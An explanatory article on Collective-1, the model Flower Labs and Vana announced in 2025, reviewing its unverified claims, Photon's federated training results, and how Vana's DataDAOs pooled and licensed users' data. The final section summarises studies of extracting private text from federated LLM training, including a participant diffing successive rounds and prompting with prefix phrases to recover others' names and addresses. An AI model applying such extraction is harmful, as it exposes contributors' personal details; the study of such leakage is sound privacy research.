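# Collective-1: the language model Flower AI and Vana trained on distributed GPUs and contributed data

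## What was announced about Collective-1 and what has been released

In March 2025, two startups, Flower Labs and Vana, announced Collective-1, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Flower Labs, also called Flower AI, makes software for training AI on computers and data that stay in different places. Vana runs a network through which people pool their personal data. The companies presented Collective-1 as the first foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) to belong to the people whose data trained it. In April 2025, WIRED reported that they had trained it on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, scattered around the world, and that the training text included private messages from X, Reddit and Telegram. As of December 2026, neither company appears to have published the model's weights (the values of its parameters), a model card, a technical report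 or any test scores.

### How training works and why it usually happens in one building

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. They start out random. In training, a program feeds the model text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have raised it. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens. The error is then

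$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the nudge.

Many GPUs share this work. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and computes a correction from its own slice of text, and the GPUs average their corrections before taking the next step. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, one set of corrections is 14 gigabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes almost two minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Connections inside a data center are hundreds of times faster. *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and Lane, 2025), a post by three Flower researchers about the company's training system of the same name, says the simplest arrangement would be "unbearably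 slow" over the public internet.

Decentralized training means training one model on computers in different places joined by ordinary internet links. Federated learning makes this practical by having the participants talk less. Each participant $k$ receives the current parameters $\theta$, takes perhaps 500 steps alone on its own data (local steps), and ends up with its own version $\theta_k$. It sends back only the change. A coordinator averages the changes from all $K$ participants,

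$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\theta_k - \theta),$$

and sends out the result, which completes one round. The two-minute transfer now happens once in 500 steps. The price is that the copies drift apart between rounds, each pulled toward its own data, and nothing guarantees that the average of several good models is a good model. Photon is largely a set of techniques for keeping that drift harmless.

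The other attraction of federated learning is that the training text never has to leave its owner. But a federated run can also use public data. In Flower's published experiments, Sani and colleagues split public collections such as C4 and The Pile among the participants. Flower's record of training models across continents is therefore good evidence about the networking problem, but it provides very little evidence about what people's private messages add to a model.

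### The two companies

Daniel Beutel, Taner Topal and Nic Lane created Flower as an open-source framework for federated learning and formed a company around it in 2023. Beutel and Topal had run engineering teams at other firms. Lane is a professor at Cambridge and earlier headed Samsung's AI center there, according to Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that accepted them. They argued that hospitals and banks hold data they cannot send elsewhere, so models should be trained where the data is stored. The company works from London and Hamburg, has raised over £23 million and has the NHS and JP Morgan as clients, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

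Vana's founders, Anna Kazlauskas and Art Abal, met in a class at the MIT Media Lab. *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, Winn's article for MIT News, describes how Vana works. People export their data from the big platforms, upload it to encrypted wallets on Vana's blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep), and join pools called DataDAOs, whose members vote on how anyone may use the data. Kazlauskas compared a DataDAO to "a labor union for data" when she spoke to CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site. In April 2025, Winn reported that the network had over a million users and more than 20 working DataDAOs.

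### From announcement to reported training

The earliest document on the partnership is Flower Labs' *Using Vana and Flower Together* (2025), a guide dated 19 March that sets out a plan for federated training. Each DataDAO would act as one participant, a secured server would average their results, and contributors would be paid once training had finished. Flower reported no such run, did not name Collective-1, and listed the choice of model architecture and the unevenness of user-uploaded data among the challenges.

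A week later, on 26 March 2025, Vana announced that the two companies were "joining forces to create COLLECTIVE-1". They launched the project at Flower's summit in London, held that day and the next. The announcement used the future tense throughout and gave no indication that a finished model existed. Vana wrote that the model "will leverage" contributed data, and Lane promised that "now with Vana we will demonstrate" what a user-owned model could do.

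Kazlauskas gave the numbers in a post on X soon afterwards: 7 billion parameters, private data from more than a million users, and a goal of 100 million users. Raymond copied the post to the research firm Delphi Digital's site in *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model*. The million is probably the size of Vana's whole network, since Winn gave the same figure for it that spring. Neither company has said how many of those people had data in the training set.

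Then, on 30 April, Will Knight reported in the WIRED article *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers* that Flower and Vana had trained the model. Five weeks was enough time to do so, as Sani and colleagues put one of Photon's 7-billion-parameter runs at about 96 hours. Their own post of 9 May lists a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter model from October 2024 and a 13-billion-parameter model then in training. Oddly, it doesn't mention Collective-1, although a model trained on real users' data would have been a good advertisement for Photon. The omission may mean little, because the post was promoting a conference paper from the previous November. But Flower already had a model of Collective-1's size before the partnership began, so the partners may simply have trained that one further.

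According to Kazlauskas, they did not. In a talk that the Thai venture investor SCB 10X wrote up that September as *Model Ownership* (2025), he described Collective-1 as a model "trained from scratch" on text from Vana's DataDAOs. Knight had reported "private as well as public data". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Knight's is more plausible on rough arithmetic. A rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for a model this size. In March 2025, Vana said its network held "tens of millions" of data points, including sleep readings, locations and car telemetry as well as messages. Even 90 million data points would have to average more than 1,500 tokens each, or over a thousand words, to reach that total, and few chat messages are that long. Vana never defined a data point, and the result would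 be different if one could be a person's entire Reddit history. If Vana used the term in its ordinary sense, though, its text alone would have been far too little for a 7-billion-parameter model, and public text must have supplied most of the rest.

### The main claims and the published support

Collective-1 has been called the "first user-owned foundation model". Ownership on Vana is supposed to give users rewards and control. Winn describes contributors getting a share of the rewards each time someone uses the model, in proportion to how much their data helped, and Kazlauskas told CoinDesk in the interview *Anna Kazlauskas* that "users can decide on what the model is allowed to do". Both depend on a model that people can use. One sign of preparation is that members of the Reddit DataDAO approved a proposal to license data to Flower for the training. The proposal, *Approve Data License Sale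 to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)* by 0x0000…ACa2, called Collective-1 "open-source, community-owned". Neither company has published a license for the model itself or an account of anyone earning from its use. The claim to be first also depends heavily on the word "foundation", because a year earlier, by Winn's account, more than 140,000 Vana users had contributed data for a model that generates Reddit posts and had kept ownership of it.

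Lane's claim about quality was a forecast. He expected the model to "outperform existing alternatives" and set a new state of the art in several important domains, which he did not name. By September 2025, the write-up of Kazlauskas's talk described community-driven AI as already able to "compete at the forefront of the industry", still with no score to support the claim. Flower published comparisons for Photon between a federated model and the same model trained centrally, which are a fair test of the training method but cannot show that Collective-1 beats Llama or Mistral at anything.

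The claim about data is the most interesting of the four, because there is an argument for it. Kazlauskas told CoinDesk that Apple and Google each have their own data, while a person can collect theirs from both, so a pool built through users can combine data from companies that would never share it. SCB 10X reported her example that a user's Spotify data might sell for $0.30 alone and $25 when combined with fashion and demographic data. But marketers value combined profiles for reasons unrelated to language modeling, so these prices don't show that the data improves a model. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the contributed messages and compare the results, but Flower and Vana have published no such test.

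She also said that 100 million users would supply 450 trillion tokens, 30 times more than any single AI company's dataset, which implies that the largest existing dataset has 15 trillion tokens. According to a machine-written summary, Summify's *AI Dev 26 x SF*, Beutel gave the same number in a 2026 talk for all the public English text worth training on. Her comparison therefore seems to be between the private data Vana hopes to collect and the public text that AI companies train on, and seems to leave out the email, messages and documents that Google or Meta already store. Vana is also far from having 100 million users. In March 2025 it planned to increase participation tenfold by the end of the year, and in October 2026 it reported 1.5 million users.

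Knight used the phrase about hundreds of computers to describe what Flower's techniques allow, but readers can easily take it as a description of this run. Neither company has published how many GPUs trained Collective-1 or where they were. The nearest documented case involves fewer sites. Sani and colleagues describe Photon linking clusters in England, Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra.

### What the companies released afterwards

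Collective-1 has no public documentation comparable to what Flower published for Lizzy, one of the models it has released since. Lizzy, released in April 2026, is an open-weight model for British users that also has about 7 billion parameters. Flower Labs' *Lizzy 7B* gives the number of layers, the vocabulary size, the stages of training and the kinds of data (public text, code and mathematics, with no mention of Vana). It also reports safety scores and benchmark results, including a score of 71.0 on a multiple-choice test of "Britishness", compared with 80.8 for the Swiss model Apertus.

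Flower Labs' catalogue, *Flower Models*, lists only Lizzy and Endeavor, not Collective-1. The company's documentation, *Endeavor*, describes Endeavor as the second member of a "model program", with Lizzy as its predecessor. Flower Labs' research list, *Leading Decentralized LLM Research*, includes Photon and several related papers but no report on Collective-1. The model may exist and belong, in Flower's view, to the partnership with Vana. That would explain its absence from the catalogue, but not why a model that its backers called open-source has no public download.

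Lane told Knight in April 2025 that Flower was partway through training a 30-billion-parameter model on conventional data and planned to train one with 100 billion parameters later that year. The post he co-wrote days later was more cautious. It said the 13-billion-parameter model was in training, promised its recipe and test results, and raised larger scale only as a question: "can we federate 100B+ parameters?" Flower has not released a finished model of 30 or 100 billion parameters. Summify mentions a 70-billion-parameter model that Flower is training with a partner of the US Department of Energy, but this is thin evidence and describes work in progress.

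Flower launched Endeavor 1.0 on 1 September 2026, making it available on request to selected organizations. Flower Labs (2026) reported a score of 92.0 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 92.6 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Endeavor does not seem to be the giant model Flower had promised, because Flower built it on other developers' open-weight models, which it does not name. Flower then added abilities from Lizzy through further training and what it calls "model integration". It gave no parameter count at launch or in the datasheet, Flower Labs' *Endeavor 1.0* (2026). Without knowing the starting models, outsiders cannot tell how much of the score comes from Flower's work. The company does not claim to have trained Endeavor across distant sites, and it mentions neither Vana nor Collective-1. Version 1.1 followed within about two months, and Flower Labs' *Endeavor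 1.1* describes it as the "third model release this year", after Lizzy and Endeavor 1.0. Flower still uses a federated approach mainly in testing, where client organizations run its evaluation tasks on their own premises and send back only cleaned results.

Vana has moved further from the project. Its business in late 2026 is data portability, in which a person gives a particular app permission to read particular data for a set time. The network records each reading and charges a fee for it. Data pooling continues under the name Data Collective, which replaced DataDAO. This business doesn't require a model that contributors own, and Vana describes none called Collective-1 on its site. Its blog archive still has the March 2025 announcement of "the World's First User-Owned AI Model", but none of the thirty posts that followed, up to mid-October 2026, has the model in its title. In a list of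 approved terms on the same site, Vana tells writers to use "data portability" and avoid "user-owned".

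## How the training system works and what its experiments found

Flower's published experiments are on the Photon models, which researchers at Flower and Cambridge trained on public text, mainly C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages. Neither Flower nor Vana has published anything showing whether Collective-1 builds on Photon-7B, the largest finished Photon model, but Photon-7B is still the best available evidence of how well the method works.

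Photon began with a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Lane, Sani and Iacob announced it in *Introducing FlowerLLM* as a record for federated training and expected to reach at least 30 billion parameters by the end of 2024. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) reported models of up to 7 billion parameters in *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated*. Sani and colleagues presented the full results in a 2025 conference paper on Photon.

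### One round of training

A Photon round is a standard federated one: the server sends out the model, each of $K$ sites trains it alone for 500 steps, and the server averages the changes. The sites use AdamW, a standard training method that keeps running averages of each parameter's recent corrections and uses them to set the size and direction of the next one. If $\Delta^t$ is the average over the sites of $\theta^t - \theta_k^t$, the model sent out minus the model sent back, the server's update is

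$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta_s\,\Delta^t.$$

Photon sets the server's step size $\eta_s$ to 1, which makes the new model the plain average of the sites' models. The server saves a copy and the next round begins. In the runs that trained models with a billion parameters or more, each site discards AdamW's running averages at the end of the round. Discarding them lets sites join and leave freely, but Flower's researchers later found it makes training less stable.

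Every site has to hold the whole model. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AdamW training takes about 18 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameters, their corrections and the running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 126 gigabytes, and the H100 GPUs in Photon's experiments have 80 gigabytes each. A site needs several data-center GPUs or a slow workaround, such as moving part of the model into ordinary memory. Someone with a gaming PC could contribute data to such a run but could hardly host a site.

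### How much communication this saves

In conventional training, which Sani and colleagues call centralized, the GPUs average their corrections at every step. The fastest way to average is in a ring, where each machine passes pieces of its numbers to the next. A piece makes $K-1$ hops while the machines add up their versions and another $K-1$ while they share the total. For a model of $S$ bytes and a slowest link of $B$ bytes per second, one exchange takes

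$$T = \frac{2S(K-1)}{KB}.$$

Exchanging Photon-7B's 14 gigabytes among four sites over links of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second takes $2 \times 14 \times 3 / (4 \times 1.25)$, or about 17 seconds.

The number of exchanges can be calculated from the speeds and computing times in the Photon paper. The centralized run processed 0.12 batches per second for 50.7 hours, or about 21,900 steps. With one exchange per step, at 17 seconds each, the exchanges take about 100 hours. Photon processed 0.032 batches per second at each site for 95.5 hours, or about 11,000 steps. With one exchange per 500 steps, its 22 exchanges take about six minutes. Sani and colleagues report 97.2 hours for the centralized run's exchanges and 0.1 hours for Photon's.

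If privacy rules forbid the sites from contacting one another, all the traffic has to pass through the server, and each exchange takes $KS/B$, or 45 seconds. Communication would still take only about 17 minutes over the whole run.

### The 7-billion-parameter experiment

Sani and colleagues placed eight H100s in each of Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, and the server in England. Each site trained on a random share of C4, so all four had similar text. Photon-7B reached a perplexity of 13.8 on held-out text, compared with 16.6 for the centralized model. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average error per token, so a value of 13.8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 13.8 equally likely tokens. Photon's advantage grew with model size, from 13.4 percent at 1.3 billion parameters to 16.9 percent at 7 billion.

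Sani and colleagues attribute Photon-7B's lower perplexity to the averaging itself, which adds noise and so tends to steer training toward parameters that also work on new text. Their own timings suggest a different cause, extra training text. Photon needed 1.9 times as much computing time as the centralized run to match its perplexity. The listed batch sizes are consistent with this, since each site processed 1,024 sequences per step, as many as the entire centralized run. At four sites, 11,000 steps therefore used about twice as much text as 21,900 centralized steps. A method that needs twice as much text to reach the same perplexity should have a higher perplexity when both models have trained on the same amount. Sani and colleagues say the two models had the same computational resources. If they mean the same GPUs or the same number of steps, Photon-7B probably owes much of its lower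 perplexity to extra text.

Photon still finished first on the clock, reaching equal perplexity in 95.6 hours against 147.9. But these totals come from a formula. Sani and colleagues took the throughput of each run, assumed a 10-gigabit link, and added communication time to computing time. Rescaling their communication hours to other link speeds changes the winner:

| Slowest link | Centralized, hours | Photon, hours |
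|---|---|---|
| 0.8 Gbps | 1,266 | 97 |
| 10 Gbps (assumed in the paper) | 148 | 96 |
| 100 Gbps | 60 | 96 |
| 400 Gbps | 53 | 96 |

Photon and centralized training perform equally well at about 22 gigabits per second. Links inside data centers run at 100 to 400 gigabits per second, so centralized training there would easily outperform Photon. At 100 gigabits per second, it would use about 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with 3,100 for Photon. Photon's real network was much slower than the assumed one. In their post on Photon, Sani and colleagues report that the slowest link in the ring, between Maharashtra and Quebec, ran at 0.8 gigabits per second. Centralized training would take over seven weeks on a network like that.

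The formula also somewhat overestimates the centralized run's time, because it assumes the GPUs wait for every exchange to finish. Conventional software sends some corrections while it computes others. With perfect overlap, the centralized run at 10 gigabits per second would take about 97 hours, and Photon's lead would almost disappear. I expect real software to fall between no overlap and perfect overlap.

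So the 35 percent saving in time applies to someone whose GPUs are already in different places with modest network links between them, but it isn't a reason to move training out of a data center.

After publication, Sani and colleagues corrected their figures for hardware efficiency, the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed that training uses. They had divided by the peak speed of the A100, but the runs used H100s, a newer chip about three times as fast. One original figure was 112 percent, which is impossible. The correction cut Photon-7B's efficiency from 22.4 to 7.1 percent and the centralized model's from 33.5 to 10.5 percent, but left the perplexities and hours unchanged. Both runs left about nine-tenths of the chips' capacity idle, so neither is a good benchmark for the cost of a well-tuned run.

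### Mixed data, lost sites and extra sites

The 7-billion-parameter run used uniform data, which no federation of real users would have. To test a harder case, Sani and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model and gave each site one kind of text (academic papers, web pages, Wikipedia or books) from The Pile, a public collection. When every site took part in every round, training went about as smoothly as with uniform data. When the server sampled only a quarter or half of 16 sites per round, progress was slower and perplexity varied more between rounds. Adding sites also shortened training less than with uniform data, because the sites' changes partly conflicted.

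Photon's results on four tidy public sources are somewhat encouraging for Collective-1, but text uploaded by users varies much more. Telegram chats differ from Reddit threads in length, language and spelling, and one person's chats differ from another's. Nobody has published a Photon run on such data.

The tests with failing sites are more convincing. In conventional training, one broken GPU can stop the whole job and force a restart from the last saved copy. Sani and colleagues had zero, one, four or seven of eight sites drop out in every round, again with a 125-million-parameter model. Training failed only when seven dropped out. With one or four missing, the model reached a slightly better final perplexity for the same total amount of text, but it needed more rounds to process that text, twice as many when four sites were missing.

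Extra sites help less than Flower's descriptions suggest. In the paper's tests of a 125-million-parameter model, going from two sites to eight quadrupled the hardware but cut the time to reach a perplexity of 35 by only 5 percent, from 10,015 seconds to 9,524. Sani and colleagues found clearer gains from adding sites when the sites exchanged changes every 64 steps, and diminishing gains when they did so every 128 or 512. Exchanging changes less often makes slow links tolerable but limits how much each new site speeds up training, which is a problem for any plan to train one model on hundreds of scattered machines.

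### Photon and DiLoCo

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind. Its sites also train alone for many steps and send back their changes. The difference is in what happens next. Photon applies the average change as it is, while DiLoCo also carries over momentum from earlier rounds. In a simplified form,

$$m^t = \beta m^{t-1} + \Delta^t, \qquad \theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \gamma m^t,$$

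where $\beta$ sets how much of the past to keep and $\gamma$ is the step size. DiLoCo's version, called Nesterov momentum, also looks slightly ahead along the direction of travel. With $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the rule reduces to Photon's.

Sani and colleagues compared Photon with DiLoCo at 125 million parameters and found Photon about twice as fast. With four sites, Photon reached a perplexity of 35 in 9,516 seconds and DiLoCo in 19,033. They attribute the gap to Photon's use of small batches with a high learning rate (the size of each local correction) that falls unusually slowly. The centralized run at this size used batches of 256 sequences and lowered its learning rate over 5,120 steps. Each Photon site used batches one-eighth as large (32 sequences) and lowered the rate over eight times as many steps (40,960). Centralized training with batches that small diverged unless the researchers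 cut the learning rate in proportion.

Photon's developers tried four values for DiLoCo's server step size and kept the smallest, 0.1, because larger ones made training unstable. But the comparison still favored Photon, whose recipe suits small batches. DiLoCo's developers had used larger batches and far more text.

In *DistP*, later work from the same group, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference between the two kinds of server step. They worked out rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, then trained 823-million-parameter models with each kind. With well-tuned settings, plain averaging scored a mean of 44.9 percent on five standard tests, and Nesterov momentum scored 45.2 percent. They prefer averaging because it has no server step size to tune, which is a sensible reason to choose Photon's rule but a much weaker claim than double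 the speed.

### Benchmark scores

Low perplexity on web pages does not guarantee a useful model. Photon-7B scored 0.263 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, and 0.524 on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a short description. Guessing would score 0.25 on either test. Scores mostly rose with model size, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.530 and the smallest of the three models scored 0.612.

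In *DES-LOC*, Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2025) trained two models on 40 billion tokens, one conventionally and the other with their own low-communication method. The conventionally trained model can be compared with Collective-1, though at 1.7 billion parameters it is only a quarter of the size. The ARC benchmark consists of school science questions, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense.

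| Test | Guessing | Photon-7B | 1.7B, DES-LOC | 1.7B, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 26.5 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 50.8 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| PIQA | 50 | 72.9 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 52.4 | 44.9 | 47.8 |

The much smaller conventional model scores clearly higher than Photon-7B on science questions but lower on common sense. Differences in how the two teams ran the tests could explain a few percentage points, but are unlikely to explain the twelve-point gap on ARC-Easy.

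Sani and colleagues attribute Photon's scores to its training text, which they did not choose with such tests in mind. The table supports them. The 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a mixture of 70 percent educational web pages and 30 percent code, mathematics and synthetic text. The DES-LOC version also beat Photon-7B on science even though its GPUs rarely exchanged results, so poor data explains Photon's scores better than federated training does.

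This means the choice of training text matters more for Collective-1 than where the GPUs were. If Collective-1 resembled Photon-7B, it would have been a weak model in 2025, far from the state of the art that Lane forecast. Training on private messages seems unlikely to improve a poor score on school science, though it might well help with casual conversation.

### Later revisions

Flower's own researchers have since retreated from the Photon paper's claim that federated training gives better models than centralized training. In the *DES-LOC* experiments, Iacob and colleagues expected conventional training to set the upper limit on quality, and it did, averaging 53.8 percent on the four tests above. DES-LOC averaged 51.6 percent, and the averaging method in which each site kept its own AdamW averages throughout scored 50.7 percent. They also warned that resetting those AdamW averages every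 round, as Photon had done in its large runs, causes sudden jumps in the error.

One remedy, which Flower adopted for the unfinished 13-billion-parameter model, is to average AdamW's running averages along with the parameters. Sani and colleagues reported that each exchange then improved the model immediately, whereas exchanges under older methods had often made it briefly worse. They also measured more than twice the throughput of conventional training over links of about 3 gigabits per second. The drawback is that each exchange carries three times as much data as sending the parameters alone, because AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter.

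DES-LOC reduces that communication by sending the slower-changing numbers less often. The sites exchange parameters every 256 steps, one set of averages a third as often, and the other a sixth as often. An exchange carries on average $1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6} = 1.5$ times the model's size instead of 3. Conventional training sends one model's worth of data at every step, so DES-LOC reduces communication by a factor of 256/1.5, or about 170.

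*MT-DAO* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, October 2025) cites the Photon paper among the evidence that training with rare exchanges lags behind conventional training. It proposes that the lag arises because AdamW's average of recent corrections fades too quickly between exchanges. The average typically keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step. After 32 steps without an exchange, only $0.9^{32}$, about 3 percent, remains of the direction the sites last agreed on, and each site is following the noise in its own data. After Photon's 500 steps, practically nothing remains. The proposed fix gives most of the weight to a slower average that keeps 99.9 percent per step, so 97 percent remains after 32 steps.

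The method worked at the model sizes tested. A model of 720 million parameters reached the same perplexity as a conventional run with 24 percent less text and in 35 percent less time. Much of that gain came from the better optimizer. Compared with a conventional run that had a similarly improved optimizer, the savings were 5 percent in text and 8 percent in time. Unlike Photon's headline training times, these were measured on real machines, four H100s connected by links of 50 to 100 gigabits per second. But the experiment does not establish that the method would still match conventional training if the GPUs exchanged results every 500 steps instead of the 32 used here, or if the model had 7 billion parameters.

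For mixture-of-experts models, researchers have also begun to relax the requirement that every site hold the whole model. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In FoMoE, each site stores and trains only some of the experts. This reduced communication by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with methods that keep full copies, without hurting perplexity. Sani, Cao and their coauthors tested it with identical sites, uniform data and a controlled network. They calculated the savings for models of around 100 billion parameters but did not train one.

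## How people's data was contributed, and what protects it

The contributed messages were the part of Collective-1's training text that rivals lacked. Public information about how people contributed them is incomplete, but it is most detailed for Reddit, so suppose a Reddit user wants to add her comments and messages.

### From a Reddit account to a trained model

A Reddit user first asks Reddit for a copy of her data. Privacy laws in Europe and California require large platforms to provide one, within 30 days according to SCB 10X. She then encrypts the file with a key from her crypto wallet and uploads it to the Reddit DataDAO.

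The pool then scores the file, as Vana's *Proof of contribution* describes. A machine on the network decrypts it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. A program chosen by the pool checks whether the data is genuine, useful, new to the pool and hers, and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The score helps determine how many of the pool's digital coins she receives. The Reddit pool turned away many people whose accounts were too new or held too little data. Kazlauskas said in The Cryptonomist's *Reddit data DAO and everything to know about Gen AI model training* (2024) that over a million people tried to join and 140,000 signed up in the first week.

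Next, software converts the file into a database that customers can query. Vana's *Stage 3*, a guide for people who run DataDAOs, recommends that the pool remove names and email addresses at this point but doesn't require it.

The members now vote on licensing the data. If they approve, the federated plan in Flower Labs' March 2025 guide begins. The model trains locally on the DataDAO's own machine, and a protected server averages the results, ideally inside trusted execution environments. Contributors are then paid based on how much data they gave or how much it improved the model.

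Only the earlier steps have left a public record connected to Collective-1:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Export, upload and screening | The Reddit pool did this from 2024 |
| Vote on a license | The Reddit pool voted in April 2025 |
| Training on the DataDAO's own machine | Flower's guide only |
| Averaging on a guarded server | Flower's guide only |
| Payment after training | Flower's guide only |

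There is some reason to think Flower skipped the local training. The Reddit DataDAO's proposal lists "Deliver dataset to Flower AI" among its next steps, which sounds like an ordinary transfer of data to the company doing the training. It might also mean giving Flower access through Vana's secure system, but Vana's undated *Data Access in Detail* describes that system as in closed alpha, an early test limited to selected users. Vana's *Confidential compute*, a newer page, lists confidential jobs that combine data from many sources as still on the roadmap, so Vana could hardly have used them for Collective-1 in early 2025.

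### The Reddit DataDAO's vote

A member identified only by a wallet address, 0x0000…ACa2, proposed the license on 21 April 2025, and voting ran from 22 to 24 April. Holders of 4.51 million RDAT, the pool's coin, voted in favor (99.4 percent), and holders of 28,820 voted against.

The tally counts coins, so it doesn't show how many of the 140,000 members took part, and a handful of large holders could have decided the result. The DataDAO's next proposal, r/datadao's *Activate vRDAT Voting System on Vana Chain Post RDAT Migration*, was meant to reduce this risk by making each extra vote cost more than the last. Ten votes would cost 100 coins, so someone with 100 times as many coins as another member would get only ten times as many votes. The proposal passed on 28 April with a similar turnout of about 4.77 million RDAT, too late to affect the Flower license.

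Members approved a limited, non-exclusive license to use part of the dataset for a set time and purpose, and the DataDAO could revoke it. The proposal required checking that contributors had consented and making the final agreement public, but it gave no price. It also included a promise to report on the data shared and the money received, but neither that report nor the signed license appears to be public. Vana did announce the completion of a similar deal in *Spotify Users Vote to Sell Their Data*, after a pool of Spotify listeners voted to license its data to the entertainment company SoloAI.

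The dates make it unlikely, though possible, that Flower waited for the vote before training the model. On 30 April, six days after voting closed, WIRED reported that the model had been trained. Photon-7B took about four days to train, so Flower would have had two days to sign the license, receive the data, prepare it and tell a journalist about the result. Kazlauskas had also described the model as "using private data" in the post that Raymond copied in March. According to Vana's *DataDAO Q2 Migration Guide*, the data-access rules that the license cites were not due to take effect until 7 April.

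Flower may have trained most of the model on other text and added the Reddit data at the end. Or it may have used the Reddit data before the members approved it, or never used it. The first explanation seems most likely, since a short final stage of training would fit into six days. No votes by the pools holding the X and Telegram messages appear to be public.

### Payment and a share in the model

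Vana said in September 2025 that contributors' typical payouts for their data were "roughly a few dollars", according to Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* (2025). SCB 10X reported that Reddit users with the highest karma, the site's score for popular posts, could earn $300 to $400. Neither report links these payouts to Collective-1.

Flower's license fee would not have gone straight to contributors either. The proposal assigned the proceeds to the DataDAO's running costs, data collection and marketing, and left contributor rewards to a separate vote. There is no public sign that this vote took place. Under Vana's general rules, the fee a customer pays to query the data also goes first to the DataDAO, which receives 80 percent, and to Vana, which receives 20 percent. In a planned later version, the DataDAO's share would be used to buy and destroy its coins, so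 members would gain only if the coin's price rose.

Contributors' coins may not amount to ownership. Vana tells contributors that they receive coins "representing ownership", but rDataDAO, the Reddit data pool, warns in its white paper that its coin, RDAT, "does not confer ownership, profit rights, or financial returns". By the pool's own account, a Reddit contributor has a vote on how the data is used, but nothing published gives her a share in Collective-1.

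A fair share would also be hard to calculate. Measuring exactly how much one person's data helped requires training the model again without it and seeing how much worse the model gets. For a million contributors, that means a million extra training runs. Vana suggests estimating how much new information each contribution adds, which takes less computation, but neither company has published such estimates for Collective-1.

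### How much text the contributors could supply

A model of this size needs 140 billion tokens. If a million people contributed equally, each would have to supply 140,000 tokens, or roughly 105,000 words, the length of a long novel. Many active social media users have written that much over the years, but a typical user probably hasn't.

The Reddit pool could have supplied only a small fraction of the total, which would have required a million tokens from each of its 140,000 members. At an average of 20,000 words per member, which seems generous, the pool would hold about 3.7 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the total, and Flower licensed only part of it.

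Vana's whole collection is harder to judge. A September 2025 headline on Vana's press page gives 12.7 million data points for Playground, its service for AI developers. Each would have to contain about 11,000 tokens on average for the total to reach 140 billion. Messages are usually far shorter than that, but Vana's guide for DataDAO owners uses "data point" to mean an uploaded file, which could hold someone's entire Reddit history. With a million contributors, 12.7 million works out at about 13 data points per person, which also fits files better than messages. Contributed text may therefore have made up more of the training data than a count of single messages would suggest. But many of the files hold sleep records, car data or listening histories, which contain little prose, so public text probably still supplied most of the tokens.

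Kazlauskas hopes for 450 trillion tokens from 100 million users, which is 4.5 million tokens, or about 3.4 million words, per person. Someone who writes 500 words a day would need over 18 years to produce that. The figure is only realistic if it includes the emails, messages and documents that people receive, most of which other people wrote.

A small amount of private text could still be valuable if it taught the model something web pages don't, but Flower and Vana haven't published a test of that.

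### What the model itself can reveal

The model can still learn the contents of files that stay on their owner's machine. If training makes an unusual passage probable enough, the model will reproduce it when someone prompts it with the beginning.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, measured this on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Four participants trained existing models further on these emails for 60 rounds, using each email once. The researchers then gave a model the first 80 percent of an email and compared its ending with the real one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of near-perfect endings rose from 0.4 percent in the first ten rounds to 1.5 percent in the last ten. A 13-billion-parameter model reached 2.0 percent. In the 30 percent of emails that the 8-billion-parameter model reconstructed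 best, it correctly filled in 44 of 118 personal details, such as names and phone numbers.

An attacker who participates in training can extract more data by comparing the models received in two successive rounds. The attacker can favor words whose probability has just risen, because someone's data must have caused the rise. In the email test, this increased leakage from the 8-billion-parameter model by 13.4 percent.

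A participant can also find other people's details without knowing how their documents begin. *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had five participants fine-tune models on Chinese legal documents. One of them, acting as the attacker, took phrases that came just before names and addresses in its own files and asked the model to continue them. In the best case, this recovered 56.6 percent of the personal details that appeared only in another participant's data. The figure somewhat overstates the danger. The researchers counted a detail as recovered if any of a very large number of outputs began with it, so some common names and dates may have been lucky guesses. The attacker also could not tell whose details they were.

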